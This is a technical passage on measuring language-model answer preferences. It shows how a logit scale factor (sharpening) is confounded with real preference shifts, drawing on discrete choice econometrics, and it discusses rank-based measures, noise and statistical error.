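The sum is the average logit, weighted by probability. An option gains probability only while its logit is above this average, and the average rises as probability moves towards the most likely option. The second most likely option can therefore gain probability at first and lose it later. With four options whose logits are 1.0, 0.8, 0 and 0, the second option has 32% of the probability at $\beta = 1$, 35% at $\beta = 2$, 30% at $\beta = 4$ and 17% at $\beta = 8$.

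The effect of sharpening on an option's probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a four-option question on which the correct answer has a probability of 40%. If the other three options share the rest equally, the correct answer ranks first, and doubling the scale factor raises its probability to 57%. If one of them has nearly all of the rest, the correct answer ranks second, and the same doubling lowers its probability to 31%.

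Buchanan and Foster show that their completeness index, the option mass, also depends on the scale of the logits. For example, a model might give 6% to A, 4% to B and 90% to tokens that are not answers. If that 90% is all on one token, doubling the logits cuts the option mass from 10% to 0.6%. If it is spread evenly over 900 tokens, doubling the logits raises the option mass to 85%. In both cases, the renormalised share of A rises from 60% to 69%. A higher option mass in a larger model therefore does not prove that the model has learned to answer in the required format, since sharpening could also have produced it.

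### Ceilings, and flattening that hides a shift

Sharpening also makes a real change in preference harder to detect, because the same change in margin moves the probability less when it is near 100%. Adding 0.4 to a margin of 1.0 raises the probability by 7 points, but adding it to a margin of 4.0 raises the probability by only 0.6 points. If a large model starts near 100%, a flat average probability is therefore weak evidence that its preference has stayed the same.

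A fall in the scale factor can hide a shift even in the middle of the range. Suppose large model C adds 0.4 to each of the small model's five margins, as model B does, and then halves the results, giving margins of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The average probability is 59.8%, against 59.5% in the small model, and the mean margin is 0.4 in both. Someone looking only at these two scores would conclude that nothing had changed, although model C favours the option on all five items and the small model favours it on four.

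In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, larger base models gave flatter answer distributions on lettered survey questions, though mostly because they were less biased toward particular letters.

### Letter bias that looks like indifference

Sharpening can strengthen the pull towards 50% that comes from averaging a letter-biased model's probabilities over answer orders. Suppose an answer leads by $m$ on its content, and the letter A adds $b$ to the margin of whichever answer carries it. The average probability over the two orders is

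$$\bar p = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(m+b)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(m-b)}}\right]$$

If $b$ is larger than $m$, the first term tends to 1 and the second to 0 as $\beta$ grows, so the average tends to 50%. With $m = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, the average is 57.8% at $\beta = 1$ and 58.7% at $\beta = 2$, then falls to 54.0% at $\beta = 4$ and 50.4% at $\beta = 8$. At $\beta = 8$ the model is almost certain of its answer to each prompt but gives opposite answers in the two orders. If $m$ is larger than $b$, the average tends to 100%. A small difference in content can therefore determine whether a sharp model appears indifferent or fully committed.

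In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern expresses indifference. They asked assistants to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. The researchers also fitted a model that assigns each outcome a utility, and it predicted held-out choices much better when they averaged over the two orders.

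These results show that an assistant can always pick A on one question and still respond to content on another. But an ordinary additive letter bias would produce the same pattern. The assistant would pick A in both orders whenever the content margin was between $-b$ and $b$, which includes small leans as well as exact ties. GPT-4o could therefore have slightly preferred either the $3,000 or the car.

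Sharpening also affects direct measures of letter bias. Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity index compares the probabilities of two labels that stand for the same option. With a gap of $d$ between the labels' logits at $\beta = 1$, the index is

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta |d|}}$$

The score equals 1 when there is no bias. A gap of 0.5 gives a score of 0.76, and doubling the scale factor lowers it to 0.54. This makes the bias seem worse, although the bias and the content margins have both doubled.

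Large models can still favor one answer label over others. *RBCorr* (2026), a study of response bias on ten datasets, found that larger versions of models usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels than smaller versions did. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model showed the strongest preference for option 1 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

### How transformations change a trend

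The average probability, the win share and the mean margin are all calculated from the same log-probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues' study of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks shows how much the steps between the log-probabilities and the final score can matter. They renormalised the probabilities over the offered answers, then calculated either accuracy or the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and those of a perfect answer.

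Converting a log-probability to a probability cannot change which of two models scores higher on a question, so it left rank correlations with training compute unchanged. Renormalising then lowered the correlations sharply, as the ARC Challenge figures showed. Switching to the Brier score lowered them slightly further, and switching to accuracy lowered them more. This ordering held in at least 82% of cases across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations.

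Schaeffer and colleagues explain that changes in the rivals' probabilities need not cancel out over many questions, because accuracy and the Brier score are not linear in those probabilities. Average probability is also not linear in the margins, so it depends on how the margins vary across items as well as on their mean. In the three-item example, the mean margin is 0.67. If every item had that margin, the average probability would be 66%, but it is actually 57%.

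Their results concern tests with correct answers, and they did not isolate a scale factor. A trend in preference scores may likewise come as much from the transformation used to compute the score as from the model. When sharpening is the only change, the mean margin grows in proportion to the scale factor, the average probability moves towards the win share, and the win share does not change.

A change in sharpness can even look like learning. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) contains the objection that the Brier score can improve when a model merely shifts probability among options. Suppose the correct answers to a four-option test are equally common under each letter. A model that always assigns 100% probability to A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always assigns 25% to each letter scores 0.75, even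 though neither model has any information about which answer is correct.

Conclusions about size are also sensitive to less obvious choices. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as pretraining loss falls. Only 39% of cases closely fitted a linear trend, although earlier work had often found such trends after transforming the scores. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend.

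Some transformations hide a scale factor instead of exaggerating it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures and found correlations above 0.99 between the fitted utilities. This is good evidence that the relative positions of the outcomes were stable, but it does not show that the strength of the preferences was, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged.

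### Coherence scores

Measures of coherence, or how well a model's choices fit together, can also rise when choices become nearly deterministic. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger assistants are more decisive and that their preferences contain fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. The probability of a cycle was below 1% in the largest models. But suppose a model ranks three options consistently, with margins of 0.4 between neighbours and 0.8 between the first and the last. If a researcher samples one choice for each pair, the choices form a cycle 22% of the time, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Multiplying the margins by 2 lowers this to 16%, by 4 to 5%, and by 10 to less than 0.1%, although the ranking never changes. Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable assistants, using choices sampled at a temperature of 1, so sharper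 choices could explain part of that trend. A test of weak stochastic transitivity, one of two standards used in *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), avoids this problem when the probabilities are known exactly. It requires only that x beats z at least half the time whenever x beats y and y beats z at least half the time each. Mazeika and colleagues caution that decisiveness alone does not show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". Their stronger evidence is that fitted utilities predicted the majority choices of larger models more accurately. Scaling up the margins cannot change which option has the higher probability, though it can make that option easier to identify from a limited number of samples.

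## Why preference and scale cannot be separated without an assumption

Economists had the same problem long before language models, when comparing the choices of different groups of people. In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between options, such as two train journeys that differ in price and travel time, and researchers estimate from these choices how much each feature matters. If two groups have the same preferences but one chooses more consistently, the estimates for that group will be larger for every feature.

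### Two lines of algebra

The usual tool is the logit model, which has the same form as softmax. Option $i$ has features $x_{ik}$, each feature has a preference weight $w_k$, and a scale factor $\beta$ multiplies the total:

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(\beta \sum_k w_k x_{ik})}{\sum_j \exp(\beta \sum_k w_k x_{jk})}$$

$$\beta\, w_k = (c\beta)\,(w_k/c) \quad \text{for any } c > 0$$

The weights and the scale factor appear in the first line only as a product, and the second line shows that this product stays the same if the scale factor is doubled and every weight is halved. A traveller with a weight of −0.2 per dollar and a scale factor of 1 therefore makes each choice with the same probability as one with a weight of −0.1 and a scale factor of 2. Researchers cannot tell the two apart, however many choices they observe. In statistical terms, only the product is identified. Researchers usually set the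 scale factor $\beta$ to 1 and report the products as if they were the weights.

Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns that a scale factor exists even though the data do not identify it, and that this matters most when someone applies the model in a specific context. For example, a forecast of ticket sales would show all journeys selling equally well if the scale factor were near zero, and everybody buying the best journey if it were very large.

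As in Buchanan and Foster's framework, a larger scale factor corresponds to less random noise in people's choices. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* illustrates this with a task that has a right answer. One subject clicked the redder of two coloured boxes on a screen. Over 6,100 pairs, the subject was wrong 9% of the time, with errors concentrated among the most similar pairs. The paper argues that an estimated weight can be large either because people choose an option more often on average or because they choose more decisively. In a further 7,000 pairs, the subject clicked one of the two screen positions about 60% of the time, although the redder box was in each position equally often, a bias much like a language model's towards the letter A.

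### The Swait–Louviere test

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for comparing groups in 1993. Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing* explains it with an example in which Poles and Belgians have identical preferences, but the Poles answer more consistently. The Poles' estimated weights, both positive and negative, are further from zero, so comparing the two groups weight by weight will show differences in preference that don't exist.

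The test compares how well several models fit people's choices. It measures fit by the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to those choices.

1. Fit each group separately, which gives log-likelihoods $L_1$ and $L_2$.
2. Fit both groups together with shared weights, but let one scale factor multiply all the weights in the second group. Call the result $L_s$.
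3. Fit both groups together with shared weights and the same scale. Call the result $L_p$.

If the groups have the same preferences, step 2 should fit almost as well as step 1. The researcher calculates $-2[L_s - (L_1 + L_2)]$ and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. A large value means a single scale factor cannot account for the difference between the groups, so their preferences differ and the test stops. Otherwise the researcher calculates $-2(L_p - L_s)$, and a large value means the groups differ in scale.

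The chi-squared comparison needs a number of degrees of freedom, which Sawtooth Software gives as $K+1$ for $K$ weights. Counting parameters gives $K-1$ instead, because the separate fits have $2K$ free parameters and the shared fit has $K+1$. With a single weight this is zero, as it should be, because a scale factor can always reconcile two weights of the same sign. With seven weights, using $K+1$ raises the 5% threshold from 12.6 to 15.5 and makes real differences in preference harder to detect.

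A researcher using this test cannot conclude that two groups differ in both preference and scale, because once the relative sizes of the weights differ between the groups, the groups no longer share a set of weights against which to measure scale.

### The five-item example as a regression

The same reasoning applies to the five-item example, with each item's margin treated as a weight. Multiplying the small model's margins by 2 reproduces all of large model A's, so A passes the test perfectly. No single factor does this for large model B. The closest by least squares is 1.5, which gives a margin of −0.3 on the fifth item, where B's margin is 0.2.

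With sampled answers, the misfit in model B would be hard to see. By a large-sample approximation, a researcher would need more than 400 answers per item from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. When the probabilities are available, it is simpler to regress the large model's margins on the small model's:

$$m'_i = a + b\,m_i$$

| | Slope $b$ | Intercept $a$ |
|---|---|---|
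| Large model A | 2 | 0 |
| Large model B | 1 | 0.4 |

Both lines pass exactly through all five points. Reading the slope as sharpening and the intercept as a shift gives the right answer here because the example was built that way, but with real models that reading requires an assumption.

Let $s_i$ be the real change in the model's preference on item $i$, in the small model's units, and let $\beta$ be the large model's scale factor relative to the small one's. The large model's margin is then

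$$m'_i = \beta\,(m_i + s_i)$$

and the regression gives

$$b = \beta(1 + r), \qquad a = \beta(\bar s - r\,\bar m), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, m_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(m_i)}$$

The slope equals the scale factor only if $r = 0$, meaning the real changes in preference are uncorrelated with the small model's margins. In that case the intercept is $\beta \bar s$, the average shift multiplied by the scale factor. The regression can't test whether $r$ is zero, because it recovers only the combinations above.

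Here are two accounts of each large model, and both reproduce its margins exactly:

| Assumed scale factor | Change in A's preferences | Change in B's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five double in strength | All five rise by 0.4 |
| 2 | None | −0.3, −0.1, 0, +0.1, +0.3 |

If B's scale factor is 2, its average preference has not changed, but its strongest preference has weakened and its one preference against the option has reversed. Under either account, B favours the option on the fifth item, and its margins are not proportional to the small model's. The data can therefore show that B's preferences shifted, but the size of the shift depends on the assumed scale factor.

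The assumption that $r = 0$ is doubtful for base models, because learning can produce the same pattern as sharpening. Suppose that in the training data, the option is chosen 88%, 77%, 69%, 60% and 40% of the time on the five items. Model A gives these same probabilities, so it has learned the proportions exactly. The small model has learned only part of the pattern, and its margins are half as large. The regression gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0 because A predicts the text better, not because A is too sharp for what it has learned.

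Noise in the small model's margins causes a different error. The margins in the example have a standard deviation of 0.4, and Mohammadi found that four invisible characters could move a margin by about that much. If quirks of the prompts added random noise of the same size to the small model's margins, they would halve the slope over many items. Model A would then have a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about 0.4, the same as model B, although A's points would be scattered around the line. Averaging each margin over many wordings of the question reduces the problem.

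### The dispute over scale and taste

The Swait–Louviere test compares groups that the researcher has already defined. It is harder to divide the differences among individuals within one group into differences of taste (what people want) and differences of scale (how consistently they choose). From the late 1990s, Louviere and several co-authors argued that much of the variation researchers attributed to taste was actually variation in scale.

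Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tested the idea on ten sets of survey choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Their mixed logit model lets every weight vary from person to person, usually following a bell curve. Another model gives everyone the same relative weights but lets the scale vary. They also built a general model that allows both kinds of variation.

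Scale is appealing because it explains a lot with few parameters. With ten features, a mixed logit needs 55 numbers to describe how the weights vary and move together, while the scale model needs one. Fiebig and colleagues compared the models using statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters. By two of the three criteria, a model with varying scale scored best on all ten data sets, with the general model best on seven and the pure scale model best on three. These models better described both people who decided almost entirely on one feature and people whose choices looked nearly random. In simulated data with a known amount of scale variation, the general model recovered that amount accurately, with an average estimate of 0.891 against a true value of 0.890 in one experiment.

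The simulations show that the method works when the data come from the assumed model, but they can't show that real people fit that model. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that variation in scale can't be distinguished by observation from all of a person's weights being proportionally larger or smaller.

Hess and Rose (2012) argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the two cannot be separated. If scale varies, all of a person's weights rise or fall together. A mixed logit with correlated weights can already describe that pattern, so a better fit from adding a scale term may only mean that the new model is more flexible.

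They showed this with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between two routes that differed in time and cost. Every model in the table below allows the weights for time and cost to be correlated. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Assumed distribution of the weights | Log-likelihood without varying scale | With varying scale | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (a bell curve) | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
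| Lognormal (one sign only, with a long tail) | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

Multiplying normal weights by a lognormal scale gives them a new and more flexible distribution, and adding scale seems to help enormously in that case. The product of two lognormals is just another lognormal, so the two models in the second row are equivalent. Once both models could take the same shapes, the apparent evidence for scale vanished, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining gap to simulation error.

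Assuming that only scale varies can also distort the results. When Hess and Rose fitted such a model to the Danish data, the estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from 37.91 to 8.65 kroner.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give an example of why the sources of a correlation between preference weights can't be separated. Suppose people's weights for rebates and for cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3. Some people like any financial incentive, which raises the correlation. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in scale raise it again. The 0.3 is the combined result, and no analysis of the choices can determine how much each source contributed. A researcher can report at most that the data are consistent with scale as the only source of correlation, and they could also appear so because there are too few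 data to reveal the other sources.

Hess and Train also object that many applications of the general model do not scale every term they should. Choice models often include a constant for each option, which captures its appeal apart from its listed features. Fiebig and colleagues did not scale these constants, partly because the estimates tended to become very large when they did. A real difference in scale would multiply the constants too, so Hess and Train conclude that such a model does not allow for scale variation at all.

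Researchers who use scale models largely concede that they cannot separate preference from scale without an assumption. In *Key Issues and Potential Solutions for Understanding Health Care Preference Heterogeneity*, a commentary on a 2017 symposium, Groothuis-Oudshoorn, Flynn and colleagues call the confound "perfect" and accept that no method in use is certain to separate the two. One of them owns a company that makes software for such models, so the concession goes against his commercial interest. They still defend modelling scale, because ignoring it may lead to false conclusions about preferences, and they recommend a second source of data, such as another choice survey or a measure of attitudes.

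Hess and Rose suggest measuring scale with information from outside the choices. Hess and Stathopoulos (2013) did this in *Linking response quality to survey engagement* by relating scale to how engaged people were with the survey. Hess and Rose also exempt from their criticism work that ties scale to known characteristics, including Swait and Louviere's, but they warn that unrecorded differences in taste can still affect the estimate.

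The problem matters more in some settings than in others. Hess, Hensher and Daly looked for signs of fatigue in several choice surveys and found that allowing for differences in scale had little or no effect on their main results. That finding is weak evidence about language models, whose logits could differ in scale for quite different reasons.

Hess, Rose and Train are right that preference and scale cannot be separated without an assumption, and their opponents' own algebra supports them. The remaining disagreement is about whether a simple assumption about scale is useful enough to adopt. A comparison of two language models is closer to the Swait–Louviere case than to the disputed one, because the researcher knows which model gave each answer. The researcher therefore doesn't have to guess how scale is distributed among individuals, but still has to assume something about what the two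 models have in common.

### What is different about language models

Researchers can calculate a base model's margin for a given prompt directly from the logits, whereas with people they see only which option each person chose and must infer the probabilities. The calculated margin has no sampling error and doesn't require assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. Researchers can therefore check whether model A's margins are exactly twice the small model's by dividing one by the other.

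The researcher can also observe the letter bias, which corresponds to the constants in a choice model. Scaling up the logits would increase this bias and the content margins by the same factor, yet Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the bias weakens in larger base models. If a larger model's content margins doubled while its letter bias halved, a single scale factor could not explain both changes. Either the content margins reflect a real change, or the model learned to ignore the letters, or both.

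Exact margins still don't define a unit of preference. A given margin means the same odds in any model at a temperature of 1, so log-odds are a good unit for a model's behaviour. Treating them as a unit of preference also requires assuming that equal odds mean equally strong preferences in both models. As Hess and Train put it, utility has no units. Setting $T = 1$ for both models is a convention, like an economist's decision to set $\beta$ to 1, and doesn't justify that assumption.

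Adding more questions helps partly separate preference from scale. If a larger model's margins double on questions about taxes but not on unrelated ones, a general rise in scale is a poor explanation for the change on taxes. If they double on every subject, the model may be sharper in general or have stronger preferences about everything, and the margins are the same in both cases. A researcher can cancel a common scale by taking ratios of margins, or choose a temperature that makes the two models equally sharp, but each method assumes that some quantity is the same in both models.

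### Is decisiveness part of a preference?

A marketer comparing two groups of customers has good reason to treat decisiveness as a nuisance. If both groups want the same product but one answers the survey more attentively, that difference should not affect what the company offers them. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* takes this view and warns that mistaking scale for preference can lead to the wrong marketing strategy. It also says scale is harmless when a researcher studies only one group, because it multiplies all of that group's weights equally.

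On the other view, how reliably someone chooses an option is part of how much they prefer it. A person who picks tea over coffee 99 times out of 100 seems to have a stronger preference than one who picks it 55 times, even though both rank tea first. Wang and colleagues measure preference strength in assistants as the average distance of win probabilities from an even split, so more decisive choices count as stronger preferences.

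Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues report a related disagreement at their symposium. Some participants assumed, as psychologists do, that people are inconsistent when they repeat a choice. Others preferred the economists' account, in which apparent errors come from factors the analyst couldn't observe, so a low scale factor need not mean indecision. For example, a traveller who always takes the train with a dining car looks inconsistent in a survey that records only price and time.

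Neither account fits a base model very well. The prompt is the model's whole input, so when the prompt is fixed, no unrecorded feature influences the answer, and the model computes the same probabilities every time. Randomness enters only when a program samples from them. Across prompts, though, the wording can act like an unrecorded feature. A model that gives an option 95% on six wordings of a question and 5% on the other four averages 59%, the same as a model that gives it 59% on all ten. The first model is decisive on every wording but easily swayed by wording, so decisiveness has to be measured on each prompt before averaging.

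A researcher who wants to predict what a model will write should keep the scale factor. If the probability of an answer rises from 73% to 88%, its rival will appear in about 12 of 100 samples instead of 27, whatever caused the change. But if the question is whether larger models favour different answers or rank their priorities differently, the researcher should treat the scale factor as a nuisance parameter, since it can raise the score without changing either.

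It is harder to tell whether larger models prefer the same things more strongly, because that requires a measure of strength that doesn't come from the margins. For base models, one candidate is the proportion of training documents that give each answer. If a larger model's wider margins bring its probabilities closer to those proportions, the model has learned more about what people write. If its probabilities become more extreme than the proportions, the excess is sharpness that the text doesn't support. Counting the documents would be laborious because people express the same opinion in many ways, and it is possible only where the training data are public, as they are for Pythia.

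## Rank-based measures: what they remove and what they miss

A researcher who only wants to know which answers a model favours can rank them without a unit of preference. The ranking stays the same when every margin between answers doubles.

### Four measures of order

Suppose an item offers several answers, and the option of interest has the logit $z_i^*$ on item $i$. Its rank is one more than the number of rivals with a higher logit:

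$$r_i = 1 + \#\{j : z_{ij} > z_i^*\}$$

Yan and colleagues' rank-based error is the same count without the added one, taken over the whole vocabulary for the correct token.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Win share | Share of items on which the option beats a chosen rival |
| Top-choice rate | Share of items with $r_i = 1$ |
| Mean rank | Average of $r_i$, where lower means more favoured |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between two models' orderings of the same things |

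With only two answers, the top-choice rate equals the win share. To calculate a rank correlation, the researcher ranks the same $n$ things in both models and takes the difference $d$ between each thing's two ranks. The things can be the answers to one question or a set of items ordered by margin. If there are no ties, Spearman's formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If two models rank five items the same way except that the top two are swapped, it is 0.9.

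### Why a scale factor cannot change them

Take two single-token answers $i$ and $j$ and multiply all the logits by a positive number $\beta$. Their odds become

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{\beta(z_i - z_j)}$$

When every logit is multiplied by a positive $\beta$, the ratio of two answers' probabilities becomes $e^{\beta(z_i - z_j)}$. This is above 1 exactly when $z_i > z_j$, as it was before the multiplication. Every pair of answers therefore keeps its order, so the ranks and any score calculated from them stay the same. Renormalising over the offered answers doesn't change the order either, because it divides all their probabilities by the same sum.

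The five-item example confirms this for large model A, whose margins are twice the small model's. Large model B adds 0.4 to each margin.

| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win share and top-choice rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean rank | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Rank correlation with the small model, across items | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rank correlation does not detect the shift in model B, because adding the same amount to every margin leaves the items in the same order. Scale factors that differ between questions would leave the win share unchanged, but they could change the rank correlation by reordering the items. For example, doubling only the second item's margin, from 0.6 to 1.2, would move that item above the first.

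The proof applies to single tokens, and it doesn't hold for some common ways of combining probabilities. If one answer has two token variants at 25% each and its rival has one token at 40%, the first answer leads. Doubling the logits puts the rival ahead, with 56% of their combined probability. Sharpening can also reverse the ranking when probabilities are averaged over several wordings. If three wordings of one question gave margins of 3, −0.5 and −0.5, enough sharpening would do so. Averaging the margins avoids the problem. With two answer orders and an additive letter bias, either average works, since the mean probability is above 50% exactly when the content margin is positive. The ranking of answers with several tokens can also change with temperature.

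### Preferences that are already ahead

Once an option leads on every item, its win share cannot rise, however strong the preference becomes. An option with a margin of 0.5 on every item (odds of about 1.6 to 1) has a win share of 100%, the same as one with a margin of 3 on every item (about 20 to 1).

Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024), in *Black Big Boxes*, reported both kinds of score, win share and mean margin, for eight Pythia base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They took 9,396 English sentences with two adjectives before a noun and compared the log-probability of the original phrase, such as "large wooden box", with that of the swapped phrase, "wooden large box". The share of sentences in which the original order was more probable rose from 85.0% in the smallest model to 91.7% in the largest, but it levelled off at 1 billion parameters, while the mean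 margin kept growing with size.

Jumelet and colleagues conclude that larger models become more certain about adjective order. Above 1 billion parameters, either a larger scale factor or a real strengthening of preferences that already pointed the right way would produce this pattern. Below that size, the rise in win share suggests a shift in the margins. That shift may reflect learning, because the original order is close to a correct answer. The order of the two adjectives that is more common in Pythia's training data matches the original order in 86.8% of the sentences.

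Similar win shares can also hide differences in which preferences are strongest, even when models agree on most items. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B favored the original order in 89.0% and 90.6% of the sentences, but their margins had rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.84 with those of the largest Pythia model.

### Near-ties and error bars

An item with a margin of 0.01 counts as much towards the win share as one with a margin of 5, although a very small change in the logits can flip the first. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), running the same text through Qwen2.5-0.5B in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions. The two runs probably differed only in the order of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Every flip occurred where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other.

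Changes to the text flip more answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the wording varied. The total score can hide such changes. When the tests in *perturber* (2026) replaced words in school science questions with easily confused ones, accuracy barely moved, but about fifty answers changed in each model, with similar numbers going from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A win share should therefore come with the number of items that changed in each direction.

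*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that adding irrelevant text changed a multimodal model's margin $m$ to approximately $am + b$. Preferences flipped most often on items with small margins. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is −0.3, any margin between 0 and 0.375 becomes negative. In the five-item example, that would flip the item with a margin of 0.2 and lower the small model's win share from 80% to 60%.

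Researchers can report near-ties separately by giving the shares of items on which the option is ahead, tied or behind. But a fixed threshold in log-odds makes the result depend on scale again, as it does when counting clear preferences. A better threshold is based on how much each model's margins vary between wordings, for example twice the standard error of an item's average margin. Sharpening multiplies the margin and its standard error by the same factor, so the classification stays the same.

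The win share also depends on which items the researcher happened to choose. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing two models on the same questions and calculating the error from the differences question by question. Suppose a small model favours an option on 330 of 500 items and a large one favours it on 355, a rise of five points. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. But if the large model gained 40 items and lost only 15, the paired standard error is

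$$\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{40 + 15 - \frac{(40-15)^2}{500}} = 0.0147$$

The rise is more than three times the standard error of 1.5 points. If 150 items had been gained and 125 lost, the standard error would be 3.3 points and pairing would not have helped.

Paraphrases of one question should not count as separate items, because their margins tend to be correlated. A bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole items with replacement, keeping all the wordings of each item, and recalculating the difference between the models for each resample. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 1,000 resamples, each with the same items for every model.

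### Less noise can look like more preference

The main weakness of rank measures is that random variation between items also affects them. Suppose a model has the same underlying preference $\mu$ on every item, and quirks of each item add noise $\varepsilon_i$, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$m_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{expected win share} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

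Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With a preference of 0.4 and noise of 1, the option is ahead on 66% of items. If a larger model has the same preference but half the noise, the option is ahead on 79%.

| | Mean margin | Noise | Win share | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.4 | 1 | 66% | 58% |
| All margins doubled | 0.8 | 2 | 66% | 62% |
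| Noise halved | 0.4 | 0.5 | 79% | 59% |
| Preference doubled | 0.8 | 1 | 79% | 66% |

Doubling all the margins doubles both the preference and the noise, so their ratio and the win share stay the same. Halving the noise doubles the ratio, so the win share rises as much as if the preference had doubled. The average probability is much less sensitive to noise in this example and rises by only one point. A win share that grows with model size is therefore good evidence against pure sharpening, but it doesn't show that the preference grew.

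Using the mean margin alongside a rank-based measure helps only if the scale factor is known. Halving a model's noise and then doubling all its margins produces exactly the same margins as doubling its preference and leaving the noise unchanged.

Methods that fit utilities to choices have the same ambiguity. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives each concept a utility with a noise level fixed at 1, and the chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

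$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A choice made 66% of the time implies a utility gap of 0.57, and one made 79% of the time implies 1.13. If a larger model is less noisy, its fitted gaps widen even if its preferences are no stronger. Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each outcome, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others but leaves the overall scale unidentified.

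### Does noise shrink with size?

Larger assistant models usually answer more consistently. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) measured how often answers to reworded questions agreed in meaning. The score was 36.8% for Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, 32.1% with 13 billion and 47.7% with 70 billion. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added typing errors and dropped accents or apostrophes in French questions. At the higher of two error rates, accuracy fell by 1.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 points in Qwen3-32B. These results could come from smaller noise or larger margins, because an answer flips only when the noise exceeds the margin. In the second study, the damage to the models' probabilities did not consistently shrink with size.

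There is less evidence for base models, and it is mixed. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested pretrained Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Larger models often did worse on two kinds of logical consistency, transitivity and forward implication. The paper attributes this to systematic changes in how models spread probability over related statements, so the result doesn't show that wording noise grew. But it does make it risky to assume that larger models are more consistent in every way.

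*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measured the rank correlation between each model's orderings of the answers to paraphrased questions (its self-correlation). This was above 0.73 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and below 0.2 for every other model. Yet the Qwen model's probabilities changed more between paraphrases than those of several models with less stable rankings, so stable ranks do not guarantee stable probabilities. Low self-correlation also limits the measured agreement between models. By a standard approximation, two models with identical preferences but self-correlations of 0.2 and 0.73 would have a rank correlation of only about 0.38.

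In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) asked assistants with between 7 and 70 billion parameters to judge 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries. Larger models gave more consistent answers and also agreed more with left-leaning parties. To avoid counting unstable answers, Ceron and colleagues assessed political leanings only on statements where a model's stance stayed consistent under sampling, paraphrase, negation and reversed answer labels.

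Such a filter makes each remaining answer more likely to be stable, but it can exaggerate a model's lean. Suppose all the noise comes from wording and a researcher keeps only items on which four independent wordings agree. If an option has a 66% win share on each wording for one model, the filter keeps 20% of the items, and the model favours that option on 93% of those. If the win share is 79% for another model, the filter keeps 39% of the items, and that model favours the option on 99% of them. The filter also keeps different items for the two models, so a comparison of model sizes should at least use the items retained for both.

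### Estimating the noise from paraphrases

Asking each question in several wordings gives a direct estimate of wording noise. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) used three wordings to separate unstable answers from persistent inconsistencies in seven assistants' probability judgments. The method also works for preference margins. Let $m_{ik}$ be the margin on item $i$ in wording $k$, with $K$ wordings per item.

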